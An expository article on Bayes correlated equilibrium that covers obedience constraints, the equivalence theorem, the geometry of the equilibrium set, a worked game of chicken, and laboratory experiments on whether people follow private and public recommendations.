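# Bayes correlated equilibrium in two-player games: which outcomes a mediator can induce

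## What a mediator can induce, and the obedience constraint

A Bayes correlated equilibrium is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It applies when the players do not know everything that affects their payoffs. A mediator, who may know more than the players, privately recommends an action to each of them. The mediator cannot change the payoffs or force anyone to comply, so a recommendation works only if the player wants to follow it after considering what it implies about the other player and the unknown facts. The Bayes correlated equilibria of a game are all the outcomes a mediator can bring about this way.

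Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, built Bayes correlated equilibrium on correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann had proposed in 1974 for games with known payoffs. The set of outcomes it allows is useful to a regulator or a navigation service that wants to know how far it can move behaviour by releasing information alone. The same set is useful to an economist who sees what firms did, but doesn't know what information they had at the time, and wants to know which outcomes are consistent with the theory.

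### The game and the timing

Each of two players picks an action from a finite list, a₁ for player 1 and a₂ for player 2. Their payoffs, u₁(a₁, a₂, θ) and u₂(a₁, a₂, θ), depend on both actions and on a state θ, an unknown fact such as whether demand for a product will be high or low. The list of possible states is also finite. Both players and the mediator start from the same prior ψ, which gives every state a positive probability ψ(θ). In their survey *Information Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2019) call the actions, payoffs, states and prior the basic game. They distinguish it from the information structure, which consists of the signals players may receive and the probabilities of those signals in each state. A mediator can change only the information structure.

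One example is a betting game with two equally likely states, G and B. Player 2 goes left or right and gets 0 either way. Player 1 either passes and gets 0 or bets. Her bet wins 1 if player 2 goes left in state G or right in state B, and loses 1 otherwise.

The mediator first commits to a decision rule σ, which gives the probability σ(a₁, a₂ | θ) of each pair of recommendations in each state. Nature then draws the state. The rule produces a pair of recommendations, and each player sees only his or her own. The players then act simultaneously and receive their payoffs.

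The mediator commits to a rule for sending messages before the state is drawn. The players know this rule, so they can apply Bayes' rule to whatever they hear. If the mediator could instead choose its message after learning the state, the players would ask what it gains by sending that message, and the problem would become one of cheap talk or signalling. The mediator need not learn the state itself. Bergemann and Morris give the example of a doctor who does not know the patient's condition but can choose a test whose result depends on it.

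Together the prior and the decision rule fix an outcome distribution, the joint probability of both actions and the state when everyone complies:

π(a₁, a₂, θ) = ψ(θ) σ(a₁, a₂ | θ).

Since the prior ψ is fixed, dividing π(a₁, a₂, θ) by ψ(θ) recovers σ, and the literature uses π and σ interchangeably. The 2019 survey defines a Bayes correlated equilibrium as a decision rule, whereas *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (2023) defines it as an outcome distribution. The second definition makes the prior an explicit constraint. For each state θ, the probabilities π(a₁, a₂, θ) must add up to ψ(θ) across all action pairs, because a mediator cannot change how likely each state is.

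### The obedience constraint

Suppose player 1 hears the recommendation a₁. Before the game began, the probability that she would hear it was

P(a₁) = Σ π(a₁, a₂, θ), summing over all a₂ and θ.

Her conjecture, what she now believes about player 2's action and the state, comes from Bayes' rule:

π(a₂, θ | a₁) = π(a₁, a₂, θ) / P(a₁).

She follows the recommendation if no other action b₁ does better against this conjecture. That is the obedience constraint in its first form:

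Σ π(a₂, θ | a₁) u₁(a₁, a₂, θ) ≥ Σ π(a₂, θ | a₁) u₁(b₁, a₂, θ), for every b₁.

Both sides of the obedience constraint use the same belief, because disobeying changes player 1's payoff but not what she has learned. She also assumes that player 2 will follow the mediator's recommendation, so the constraint covers only one player's deviation at a time, as in any equilibrium.

Every term in the inequality has the same denominator, P(a₁). Multiplying through by it gives the second form:

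Σ π(a₁, a₂, θ) [u₁(a₁, a₂, θ) − u₁(b₁, a₂, θ)] ≥ 0, for every a₁ and b₁.

The bracket contains only known payoffs, and each unknown probability appears once, to the first power. The constraint is therefore linear in π, which the conditional form concealed. The linear version also copes with recommendations that the mediator never sends. For those the conjecture would require division by zero, while the linear inequality just reads 0 ≥ 0. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, took the same step for games with known payoffs. Player 2 has constraints of the same shape. (Players who already hold types, that is, knowledge of their own from before the mediator speaks, face one set of constraints per type, provided the mediator can condition on types without having to ask, the benchmark case in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026).)

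Why must the conjecture cover the other player's action and the state jointly? One might hope to get by with two separate beliefs, one about each. The betting game rules this out. Let the mediator always recommend "bet" to player 1 and send player 2 left in state G and right in state B. When player 1 hears "bet" she learns nothing about the state, which is still even odds, and nothing about player 2, who is equally likely to go either way. Yet she wins every time. Now reverse player 2's instructions. Her two separate beliefs are exactly as before, even odds on each, and a bet loses every time. The two rules differ only in how player 2's action goes together with the state, and that is where all of her payoff comes from. In this game her constraint for "bet" is

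π(bet, left, G) + π(bet, right, B) ≥ π(bet, left, B) + π(bet, right, G),

so that bets must win at least as often as they lose. Her constraint for "pass" is the reverse inequality with "pass" in place of "bet": the bets she forgoes must not be winners on balance. Player 2, who earns nothing in any case, will follow anything.

### Why recommendations are enough

The central theorem of the subject is that a mediator who publishes forecasts, gives private hints, or shows each player part of a data set cannot induce any outcome that it could not induce by recommending actions. Formally, an outcome distribution is a Bayes correlated equilibrium if and only if some information structure has a Bayes Nash equilibrium that produces it. (In a Bayes Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy mapping information to actions, and each strategy is a best response to the other.) *Bayes correlated equilibrium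 and the comparison of information structures in games* (Bergemann and Morris, 2016) proves a more general version in which the players begin with signals of their own. Without such signals, both directions of the proof are short.

Suppose an outcome distribution π respects the prior and satisfies every obedience constraint. We can construct an information structure whose signals are the recommendations themselves, sent with probabilities σ(a₁, a₂ | θ) in state θ. Each player's strategy is to play the action named in their signal. The obedience constraints are exactly the conditions for these strategies to be best responses, so the strategies form a Bayes Nash equilibrium that produces π.

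For the other direction, take any information structure with finitely many signals. Signals s₁ and s₂ arrive with probability φ(s₁, s₂ | θ) in state θ. Take any Bayes Nash equilibrium of the resulting game and write β₁(a₁ | s₁) for the probability that player 1 plays a₁ on seeing s₁, with β₂ likewise for player 2. The outcome distribution is

π(a₁, a₂, θ) = ψ(θ) Σ φ(s₁, s₂ | θ) β₁(a₁ | s₁) β₂(a₂ | s₂), summing over s₁ and s₂.

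Adding this up over all action pairs gives back ψ(θ), so π respects the prior. For obedience, fix a signal s₁ at which player 1 sometimes plays a₁. Because a₁ is a best response there, every alternative b₁ satisfies

Σ ψ(θ) φ(s₁, s₂ | θ) β₂(a₂ | s₂) [u₁(a₁, a₂, θ) − u₁(b₁, a₂, θ)] ≥ 0, summing over s₂, a₂ and θ.

We multiply this inequality by β₁(a₁ | s₁). At signals where she never plays a₁, both sides become zero, so the inequality still holds. Summing over all her signals s₁ gives the linear obedience constraint for a₁ against b₁, applied to π. The same argument works for player 2, which completes the proof.

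To see the addition in the betting game, suppose player 2 has noisy information about the state and goes left or right accordingly, while player 1 learns only how accurate that information is. Half the time it is right with probability 0.9, and a bet is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The other half it is right with probability 0.6, and a bet is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Player 1 bets in both cases. If a mediator merges the two signals into a single recommendation, "bet", the bet is worth the average, 0.5, and she still wants to make it. In general, a player who would choose the same action after each of several messages will also choose it when told only that one of those messages arrived.

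Merging discards information. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review of Aumann's founding paper and the work that followed it, report Bach and Perea's point that an equilibrium and its relabelled version yield the same outcomes but may involve different beliefs when players choose. The relabelled version can also have additional equilibria in which players disobey. The theorem is therefore useful to a mediator that can assume players will follow the obedient equilibrium. Whitmeyer (2026), in *What it is to Obey*, proves that no weaker assumption is sufficient in general for games with an unknown state.

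### The shape of the set

With two actions for each player and two states, an outcome distribution consists of eight probabilities. The four probabilities for each state must sum to that state's prior probability, and these two equations leave six dimensions. Obedience adds four inequalities, because each player can receive either of two recommendations and has one way to disobey each. The only other restriction is that no probability may be negative.

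More generally, if the players have m and n actions and there are k states, the distribution has mnk entries, which must satisfy k equations from the prior and m(m − 1) + n(n − 1) obedience inequalities. With ten actions each and five states, there are 500 unknowns and 180 obedience constraints, which is a small problem for a computer.

The set of Bayes correlated equilibria is a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid in any number of dimensions, because it is defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities on numbers between 0 and 1. Convexity here means that if players would follow recommendations drawn from π, and would also follow recommendations drawn from π′, then they would follow a mediator that secretly tosses a coin to choose between the two. This holds because each obedience constraint for the mixture is the same mixture of the two original constraints.

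The polytope is never empty, as Whitmeyer shows with a short argument. Averaging each player's payoffs over the states, using the prior as weights, gives an ordinary game with known payoffs. By Nash's theorem, this game has an equilibrium, possibly with randomised actions. Suppose the mediator draws the two recommendations independently from that equilibrium and ignores the state. Player 1 then learns nothing from her recommendation, so her expected payoffs are those of the averaged game, and the recommended action is a best response in it. Nash's theorem relies on a fixed-point argument, which is more advanced than a set defined by linear inequalities requires. Forges and Ray point to elementary proofs that a correlated equilibrium exists, by Hart and Schmeidler in 1989 and by Nau and McCardle in 1990, which use only linear duality. Applied to the averaged game, these proofs also show that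 the polytope is nonempty.

Six dimensions are too many to draw, and people usually want to see the pair of expected payoffs. Player 1's expected payoff is Σ π(a₁, a₂, θ) u₁(a₁, a₂, θ), which is linear in π, and so is player 2's. A linear map sends a polytope to a polytope, so the set of possible payoff pairs is a polygon, or in some cases a segment or a single point. Every corner of this payoff region comes from at least one vertex of the original set, where a vertex is a point that is not a mixture of other points in the set. But many vertices map to points inside the polygon or along its edges rather than to corners. In the betting game the region is a segment, because player 1's expected payoff can be anything from 0 to 1 and player 2's is always 0.

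A mediator that assigns a value v(a₁, a₂, θ) to each combination of actions and state chooses π from the polytope to maximise Σ π(a₁, a₂, θ) v(a₁, a₂, θ). The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which reliable algorithms can solve, and some vertex always attains the best value. With two actions per player and two states, a vertex must satisfy eight independent constraints with equality. The prior gives two of these and obedience at most four, so at least two of the eight probabilities are zero. The best decision rules therefore tend never to send some recommendations in some states.

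Suppose a bookmaker mediates the betting game and wants player 1 to lose as often as possible. Let w be the probability that player 1 bets and wins, and l the probability that player 1 bets and loses. Obedience requires w ≥ l, because otherwise player 1 would stop betting. Since w + l ≤ 1, l can be at most 1/2. The bookmaker reaches this limit by always recommending "bet" and having player 2 toss a coin.

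The polytope does not depend on v, so Bergemann and Morris solve such problems in two steps. They find the feasible set once, then choose from it. A mediator with new aims need only repeat the second step. Nash equilibrium is less convenient because it requires the players to randomise independently. Its conditions therefore involve products of unknown probabilities, and the set of solutions can fall into separate pieces.

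### Where the concept came from

According to Forges and Ray, Aumann's 1974 paper was mainly about what happens when players base their choices on events whose probabilities they may disagree about, such as horse races and elections. Correlation with agreed probabilities was a special case. In one example, a device has three equally likely outputs. Player 1 learns only whether the first came up, and player 2 learns only whether the third did. In a certain three-by-three game, this gives each player an expected payoff of 5, compared with 14/3 in the best Nash equilibrium. The device does not recommend actions, and the 1974 paper does not contain the result that recommendations would do as well. In 1978, Moulin and Vial referred to that result as already known, and Aumann used it in his 1987 paper.

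In 1982, Roger Myerson placed the idea within mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen result. Myerson's mediator first collects reports from players with private information and then sends recommendations, so the players must be willing to report honestly as well as obey. In 1993, Françoise Forges listed five definitions of correlated equilibrium for games in which players have private information. In all five, the mediator adds no information about the state beyond what the players already know between them. Such a mediator would not help player 1 in the betting game, because if player 2's action cannot depend on the state, her bet is worth zero on average whatever he does.

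Bergemann and Morris removed that restriction. Their mediator can condition on a state that no player knows, which they observe makes their definition weaker than the weakest in the earlier literature. They concede that this would look contrived in a definition written from scratch, but the equivalence theorem needs it. Players may have learned something about the state, and a mediator who couldn't use the state couldn't reproduce what they then do. With only one player, the concept reduces to Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow studied in 2011.

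### A real party or an analyst's device

On the literal reading, a mediator with its own aims chooses what to reveal. The standard example is a government that wants firms to invest. This reading assumes that the mediator can commit in advance to what it will reveal, which is doubtful. An agency that has promised to issue a discouraging report in bad times will be tempted to withhold it when bad times come. Bergemann and Morris accept that the assumption may be problematic in many settings, but defend it as a benchmark.

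On the other reading, which they call metaphorical and which interests them more, no mediator exists. The analyst knows the basic game but not what the players have learned. Listing every possible information structure and solving each one would be hopeless. By the theorem, the Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that this list would produce, so the analyst can calculate them by imagining a mediator. *Information Design in Multi-stage Games* (2021) makes the same point about games with several rounds, where the "omniscient" mediator is best regarded as an abstraction. The mediator's goal becomes whatever quantity the analyst wants to bound. In the lecture slides *Static Information Design* (2016), Bergemann and Morris ask for the lowest expected revenue of a first-price auction over all information structures, given the distribution of the bidders' values, and find that it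 is low but positive. They also ask how much total output can vary in an economy where firms respond to shared and individual shocks, for a given variance of the shared shocks. This variation has no upper bound, so the theory predicts nothing about it without some assumption about information.

On this reading, commitment is not an issue because nobody commits to anything. The choice among equilibria also matters less, because the set already includes every equilibrium of every information structure. However, the analyst's predictions are less precise, because the set includes outcomes that depend on very peculiar information. The analysis also still assumes a common prior.

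### Why expect rational players to end up here

Aumann offered a justification for correlated equilibrium that involves no mediator. Nash equilibrium assumes that each player expects the others to play their parts, but doesn't explain why they should. Aumann replaced that assumption with a weaker one. His model has a finite list of complete descriptions of the world, each specifying everything that anyone might be uncertain about, including what every player does. Each player knows some facts about which description is true and assigns probabilities to the descriptions consistent with those facts. A player is Bayes rational if his or her action maximises expected payoff given that knowledge. Aumann proved that if all players share one prior over the descriptions, and each is Bayes rational in every one of them, the resulting distribution of actions is a correlated equilibrium.

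The proof uses the same addition as the proof of the equivalence theorem. A player's action is optimal given each piece of information that leads to it, so it is also optimal on average over those pieces, which is what the obedience constraint requires. Aumann treats payoffs as known, but if each description of the world also specifies the state θ, the same addition yields the constraints of a Bayes correlated equilibrium.

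The description of the world includes each player's own choice. Aumann argues that the players are still free to choose, because the description is written from the viewpoint of an outside observer who does not know what they will want to do. The players also do not need to randomize. Each picks a definite action, and the probabilities represent the other players' uncertainty about it.

The shared prior is harder to defend. It implies that people who disagree about probabilities must have seen different evidence. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's claim depends on it. Without it, the argument still shows that each player does the best they can given their own beliefs, but a single distribution need not describe all the players' beliefs. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in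 Noncooperative Games*, reach correlated equilibrium from a weaker version of the assumption. They start from the no-arbitrage principle from financial markets, which here means that players should not jointly behave in a way that lets an outsider make a riskless profit.

Brandl (2026), in *Axioms for Correlated Equilibrium*, instead asks which solution concepts are coherent across games. A solution concept assigns to every finite game with known payoffs a set of distributions over action pairs, which can be read as those a mediator can get players to follow. Brandl proves that correlated equilibrium is the only solution concept that meets a short list of conditions. The structural conditions are that every game has at least one acceptable distribution, that small changes in payoffs do not make the set jump in certain ways, and that mixtures of acceptable distributions are acceptable, which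 covers the mediator with the secret coin. The other three conditions concern behaviour.

Consistency requires that if players would follow a given distribution of recommendations in game G and in game G′, they also follow it when a lottery decides between the two games and they do not know the result. Correlated equilibrium satisfies this condition because the obedience constraints are linear in the payoffs as well as in the probabilities, so averaging the constraints for the two games with the lottery's probabilities gives the constraints for the lottery. Rationality, in Brandl's narrow sense, forbids recommending an action when some other single action gives a strictly higher payoff whatever the opponent does.

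The remaining condition, consequentialism, concerns duplicate actions. Suppose player 1 earns 1 from "top" if player 2 goes left, earns 1 from "bottom" if player 2 goes right, and earns nothing otherwise. The mediator always recommends "top", and player 2 goes each way half the time. Now suppose "top" has an exact copy with a different name. The mediator may divide its recommendations between the original and the copy in any fixed proportion, and player 1 must still follow them. The mediator may not use the names to pass on information. In Brandl's example, the mediator recommends the copy only when player 2 is going right, so player 1 then does better to switch to "bottom".

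A stronger condition would require her to follow even then, but no concept satisfies both it and the rest of the list. If the rationality condition is also relaxed, so that players need only use an action that beats all their others, coarse correlated equilibrium is the only concept that satisfies the list. It fits players who must decide whether to follow the mediator before hearing its recommendation.

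Brandl gives examples of concepts that fail just one requirement. Nash equilibrium fails only closure under mixing. The rule "recommend whatever maximises the sum of payoffs" fails only rationality, since it would have people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Brandl says the axioms entail that players maximise expected utility and update as Bayesians, so a reader who doubts that people reason this way has grounds to doubt the axioms, and with them the theorem's support for correlated equilibrium. The theorem also does not justify the shared prior, because the definition of a solution concept already assumes a single distribution that all players use. The result depends heavily on closure under mixing, and Brandl leaves open whether Nash equilibrium and correlated equilibrium would be the only two concepts to meet the remaining requirements without it.

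## Chicken with known payoffs

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each either dares (drives straight on) or chickens out (swerves). Each driver most wants to dare while the other swerves. If both dare, they crash. The payoffs below, with player 1's first in each pair, are the ones Aumann used in 1987.

| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 chickens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Player 1 dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
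| **Player 1 chickens** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The players know every payoff, so there is only one state. Consistency with the prior then requires only that the probabilities of the action pairs add up to 1, and a Bayes correlated equilibrium is the same as a correlated equilibrium. The mediator has no facts about the world to reveal, so it can influence a player only through what a recommendation implies about the other player's action.

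### When a player obeys

Let DC stand for the probability that the mediator recommends "dare" to player 1 and "chicken" to player 2, and define DD, CD and CC in the same way. When player 1 hears "dare", obeying pays 0 if player 2 dares and 7 if player 2 chickens, while disobeying pays 2 and 6. She obeys if

7 DC ≥ 2 DD + 6 DC, which simplifies to DC ≥ 2 DD.

When she hears "chicken", she obeys if

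2 CD + 6 CC ≥ 7 CC, which simplifies to 2 CD ≥ CC.

The game is symmetric, so player 2's constraints are CD ≥ 2 DD and 2 DC ≥ CC.

A player who dares instead of chickening gains 1 if the other player chickens (7 instead of 6) and loses 2 if the other player dares (0 instead of 2). Any game with the same gain and loss has the same correlated equilibria, even if its payoffs are different. In *Correlated Equilibrium in a Nutshell*, Amir, Belkov and Evstigneev (2017) use this fact to replace a two-by-two game with a simpler one in which both players get zero in two of the four cells.

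The gain and loss also determine when a player obeys. If a player believes that the other will chicken with probability q, daring is at least as good as chickening when q × 1 ≥ (1 − q) × 2, or q ≥ 2/3. The player therefore obeys "dare" only if q is at least 2/3, and "chicken" only if q is at most 2/3. At exactly 2/3, the player is indifferent and will follow either recommendation.

If the players randomise independently, a player learns nothing about the other from a recommendation, so q is the same after "dare" as after "chicken". A player who sometimes receives each recommendation is then willing to follow both only if q is 2/3. When this holds for both players, the outcome is the mixed Nash equilibrium, in which each plays "chicken" with probability 2/3. A mediator that correlates its recommendations can make q high after "dare" and low after "chicken".

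### The five vertices

The four probabilities add up to 1, so only three can vary freely and this polytope can be drawn in three dimensions. Its vertices can be found by hand.

Start with rules that recommend the two one-sided outcomes equally often, so that DC = CD = m. The constraints then allow CC to be anything from 0 to 2m and DD to be anything from 0 to m/2, and neither choice limits the other. The allowed pairs (CC, DD) form a rectangle with four corners:

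- At (0, 0), the mediator tosses a fair coin to decide who dares. This is a mixture of the two pure equilibria, so it is not a vertex.
- At (2m, 0), the four probabilities add up to 4m, so m = 1/4 and CC = 1/2.
- At (0, m/2), they add up to 5m/2, so m = 2/5 and DD = 1/5.
- At (2m, m/2), they add up to 9m/2, so m = 2/9. This is the mixed equilibrium.

If DC and CD differ, we can subtract the excess from the larger one. The remainder still satisfies all four constraints, and the excess is weight on a pure equilibrium. So every obeyed rule is a mixture of the following five rules, none of which is a mixture of the others.

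| Rule | DD | DC | CD | CC | Expected payoffs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 always dares | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7, 2 |
| Player 2 always dares | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2, 7 |
| Mixed equilibrium | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 14/3 each |
| Helpful rule | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 5.25 each |
| Harmful rule | 1/5 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 | 3.6 each |

In *Combinatorics of Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburg, Hollering and Portakal (2022) show that the correlated equilibria form a bipyramid in a version of chicken where two cars meet at a crossing. The bipyramid consists of two triangular pyramids joined at the base, and it has five vertices, nine edges and six faces. The polytope here has the same shape. The three Nash equilibria are the corners of the shared base, the helpful rule is the tip of one pyramid, and the harmful rule is the tip of the other. Four of the faces come from the obedience constraints,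 and the other two from the requirement that the probabilities of DD and CC cannot be negative.

### The payoff region

With player 1's expected payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, the payoff region is a kite with corners at (7, 2), (5.25, 5.25), (2, 7) and (3.6, 3.6). It is symmetric about the diagonal where both players earn the same. The mixed equilibrium, at (14/3, 14/3), lies inside the kite, although it is a vertex of the polytope. The point (6, 6), which the players would reach if both always chickened out, lies outside the kite.

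The Nash payoffs span a much smaller shape, the triangle with corners (7, 2), (2, 7) and (14/3, 14/3). The triangle is thin because its third corner is just above the midpoint of the long side, (4.5, 4.5). The kite has almost ten times the triangle's area. Aumann's example of a payoff outside the triangle is (5, 5), which the players get when the mediator recommends the two one-sided outcomes and chicken/chicken with probability 1/3 each.

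A mediator that uses only public signals can induce any mixture of Nash equilibria, and so any payoffs in the triangle, but nothing else. Once both players have seen a message, neither knows anything that the other does not, so they are back in the original game and must play one of its Nash equilibria. Their expected payoffs before the message are therefore an average over those equilibria.

A traffic light is a public signal, because a driver who sees red can infer that the other sees green. In this game a fair traffic light gives each player 4.5, slightly less than the 14/3 they would earn by randomising independently. It prevents every crash, but it also rules out chicken/chicken, which has the highest total payoff.

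For rules that treat the players alike, each player's expected payoff comes to 4.5 + 1.5 CC − 4.5 DD, an expression equivalent to one that Amir and colleagues derive. They use it to show that 5.25 is the best symmetric payoff. (They print the mixed equilibrium's payoff as 4⅓, but the correct figure is 4⅔.)

The helpful rule works only if the recommendations are private. A player who hears "chicken" knows that the other heard "chicken" with probability 2/3 and "dare" with probability 1/3, which is exactly the threshold, so she obeys. If both players could see both recommendations, each would dare whenever both were "chicken", and they would crash.

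Private signals don't always raise payoffs. In the crossing game that Brandenburg and colleagues analyse, a driver gets 1 for going while the other stops, 0 for stopping, and −99 in a crash. The rule corresponding to the one that helps in the present game tells both drivers to stop 99 times in 101 and gives each an expected payoff of 1/101. An ordinary traffic light gives each 1/2. The polytope is still a bipyramid, but the payoff region is the Nash triangle, with corners (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). This fits a general result in Calvó-Armengol's *The Set of Correlated Equilibria 2 x 2 Games* that the polytope for two-by-two games of this type has five vertices, while the payoff region has three or four. Private signals help in the present game because the drivers get a total of 12 when both chicken out, against 9 when only one does.

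### How the same mediator can help or harm

A player expects 14/3 after hearing "chicken" under the helpful rule or "dare" under the harmful rule. In both cases the other player chickens with probability 2/3, which makes either action worth 14/3. The two rules give different expected payoffs because of the other recommendation, which is "dare" under the helpful rule and "chicken" under the harmful one.

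Under the helpful rule, a player is told "dare" a quarter of the time. The other player is then certain to chicken, so daring pays 7. The expected payoff is 1/4 × 7 + 3/4 × 14/3 = 5.25. Under the harmful rule, a player is told "chicken" two-fifths of the time. The other player is then certain to dare, so the best available payoff is 2. The expected payoff is 2/5 × 2 + 3/5 × 14/3 = 3.6.

Players have reason to obey even the harmful mediator, because neither can do better by ignoring it while the other obeys. If a player always chickens, she gets 2 three-fifths of the time and 6 the rest, for an average of 3.6, the same as if she obeys. If she always dares, she averages only 2.8. To do better, both players would have to ignore the mediator together.

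Both players would be happy with a guaranteed chicken/chicken outcome, but no mediator can induce it, because a player who is sure the other will chicken gets 7 by daring and only 6 by chickening. A player told "chicken" will obey only if she believes there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other was told "dare", so the mediator must sometimes tell the other player to dare. Adding the two players' constraints for "chicken" gives CC ≤ DC + CD, so chicken/chicken can happen at most half the time. Adding their constraints for "dare" gives 4 DD ≤ DC + CD, so dare/dare can happen at most a fifth of the time.

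### Do people obey?

Duffy and Feltovich (2010), in *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, tested both helpful and harmful recommendations. In their version of chicken, both players get 0 if both dare and 7 if both chicken. If only one dares, that player gets 9 and the other gets 3. Daring therefore gains 2 if the other player chickens and loses 3 if the other player dares, so the threshold is 3/5 instead of 2/3. The kite's corners are (9, 3), (3, 9), (4.5, 4.5) and about (6.43, 6.43).

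The experiment had 192 participants, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, who played 40 rounds with changing partners. In 20 of these rounds, each player saw a private recommendation. The instructions gave the probabilities behind the recommendations and made clear that players were free to ignore the recommendations. The actions had the neutral labels X and Y. After each round, players saw the other player's action and any recommendation that player had received.

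Each group faced one of four rules. The "good" rule put 1/3 on each one-sided outcome and 1/3 on chicken/chicken. The "Nash" rule was a fair coin toss between the one-sided outcomes. The "bad" rule, like the harmful rule above, put 2/5 on each one-sided outcome and 1/5 on dare/dare. The "very good" rule recommended chicken/chicken 80% of the time and each one-sided outcome 10% of the time. The "very good" rule is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "chicken" should dare.

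| Recommendations | Payoff if everyone obeys | Share followed | Share expected from mixed equilibrium play | Actual average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Nash | 6.00 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Bad | 4.80 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Very good | 6.80 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |
| None | n/a | n/a | n/a | 5.39 |

The fourth column matters because players who ignore the mediator will still do what it recommended about half the time. Against that benchmark, people clearly followed the good and Nash recommendations and mostly ignored the others. The very good rule provides the best evidence that they were not simply trying to please the experimenters. It had the highest promised payoff but included a recommendation that went against the player's own interest, and obedience to "chicken" fell from about 75% in the early rounds to just over 50%.

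The effect on payoffs was much smaller. The good rule raised the average payoff from 5.39 to 5.44, whereas full obedience would have given 6.33. Although players followed 73% of these recommendations, both members of a pair did so only 53% of the time. Differences in average payoff between the four rules were not statistically significant.

Without recommendations, the two players' choices were close to independent, and outcomes roughly matched the mixed equilibrium. Duffy and Feltovich take this as a sign that correlated equilibrium may be hard to observe unless an outside party sends the signals. This counts somewhat against Aumann's justification, which needs no mediator, although they concede that fixed partners or a chance to talk might have produced correlation.

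### Distrust

We can relax the assumption that the other player obeys by supposing that a player expects the other to follow each recommendation with probability r and do the opposite otherwise.

Under the good rule in Duffy and Feltovich's game, a player who hears "dare" knows that the other heard "chicken" and will obey with probability r. Daring is worthwhile if the other chickens with probability at least 3/5, so she should obey if r is at least 3/5. A player who hears "chicken" faces someone equally likely to have heard either recommendation, who will therefore chicken half the time whatever r is. This is below 3/5, so she should always obey. Obeying the Nash rule is also worthwhile only if r is at least 3/5. Under the bad rule, a player who hears "dare" thinks that the other heard "chicken" with probability 2/3, so the other will chicken with probability (1 + r)/3. This reaches 3/5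 only if r is at least 4/5.

People obeyed the good rule 73% of the time and the Nash rule 67% of the time, often enough to make obedience worthwhile. They obeyed the bad rule 54% of the time, which was not often enough. This agrees with Duffy and Feltovich's comparison of players' earnings. Under the good and Nash rules, players earned more by following either recommendation. Under the bad rule, they earned more by following "chicken", but following "dare" made no significant difference.

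For the payoffs at the start of this section, the same calculation shows that the helpful rule works as long as r is at least 2/3, while the harmful rule works only if r is exactly 1. Under the harmful rule, a player told to "dare" will therefore disobey if they have any doubt about the other player. This makes the worst outcome in the set a much less plausible prediction for this game than the best one. A mediator could make the harmful rule work for some r below 1 by having the players crash less often, but the rule would then do less harm.

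Recommendation rules that would help the players can also be fragile. Duffy and Feltovich describe an earlier experiment, published by Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma in 2007. In that game, dare/dare paid 3 each and chicken/chicken paid 39 each. When only one player dared, that player got 48 and the other got 9. The mediator recommended each one-sided outcome with probability 0.375 and chicken/chicken with probability 0.25. If both players had always obeyed, each would have averaged 31.125, compared with 28.5 from a fair coin toss between the one-sided outcomes.

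With these payoffs the threshold is 0.4. A player who hears "chicken" believes the other heard "chicken" with probability 0.25/0.625 = 0.4, so she is indifferent if the other is certain to obey. If r is any lower, the other is more likely to chicken and she should dare.

People followed about 80% of the recommendations and earned much more than the mixed equilibrium predicts, but less than they would have if everyone had always followed them. Cason and Sharma concluded that players often reject recommendations, a conclusion that Duffy and Feltovich find somewhat pessimistic.

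Cason and Sharma then paired people with a computer program that always obeyed, and people followed recommendations more often. They may have trusted the program more than a person, or they may have seen no reason to be fair to it. To separate these explanations, Cason and Sharma ran a version in which another person received the program's earnings. People still obeyed, which suggests that those paired with human players had disobeyed because they distrusted the other player rather than because they cared about that player's payoff.

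### Public and private recommendations compared

The good and Nash rules in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment offered different payoffs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024) removed this difference in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*. In their game, dare/dare pays each player 2, chicken/chicken pays each player 14, and the one-sided outcomes pay 17 to the player who dares and 11 to the other. A coin toss between the one-sided outcomes gives each player 14 on average, and so does the rule that puts probability 1/3 on each outcome other than dare/dare. No correlated equilibrium has a higher total payoff.

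The coin toss is called "public" because each player can work out the other's recommendation, even though each player's screen shows only their own. Each rule was tested on 48 people at the University of York over 20 rounds with changing partners.

| Recommendation | Coin toss (public) | One-third rule (private) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Dare" | 69% | 65% |
| "Chicken" | 88% | 75% |
| All | 78% | 72% |

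Only the difference for "chicken" was statistically significant. Bone and colleagues attribute it to how much a player expects to lose by disobeying. Under the coin toss, a player told "chicken" knows the other was told "dare", and disobeying loses 9 if the other player obeys. Under the private rule, the other player is equally likely to have been told either, and the expected loss is 3. For "dare", the loss is 3 under both rules, and obedience was similar.

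Under the private rule, people followed "chicken" more often than "dare". This second result is harder to explain by incentives, because disobeying either recommendation lowers a player's payoff by 3 on average if the other player obeys. Distrust may account for it. Daring is worthwhile only if the other player chickens at least 75% of the time, and people who heard "chicken" obeyed at almost exactly that rate, so a player who heard "dare" had little to gain from obeying.

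Under the coin toss, however, the other player obeyed "chicken" 88% of the time. Someone who heard "dare" could gain about 1.5 points on average by obeying, but nearly a third of players still chickened. Bone and colleagues suggest that chickening may look safe, because it always earns at least 11 points, and that some players dislike unequal payoffs and hope for chicken/chicken. The second suggestion fits poorly with Cason and Sharma's finding that fairness was not the problem. But the games differ, and in York a player gave up only 3 points by chickening when the other player chickened too.

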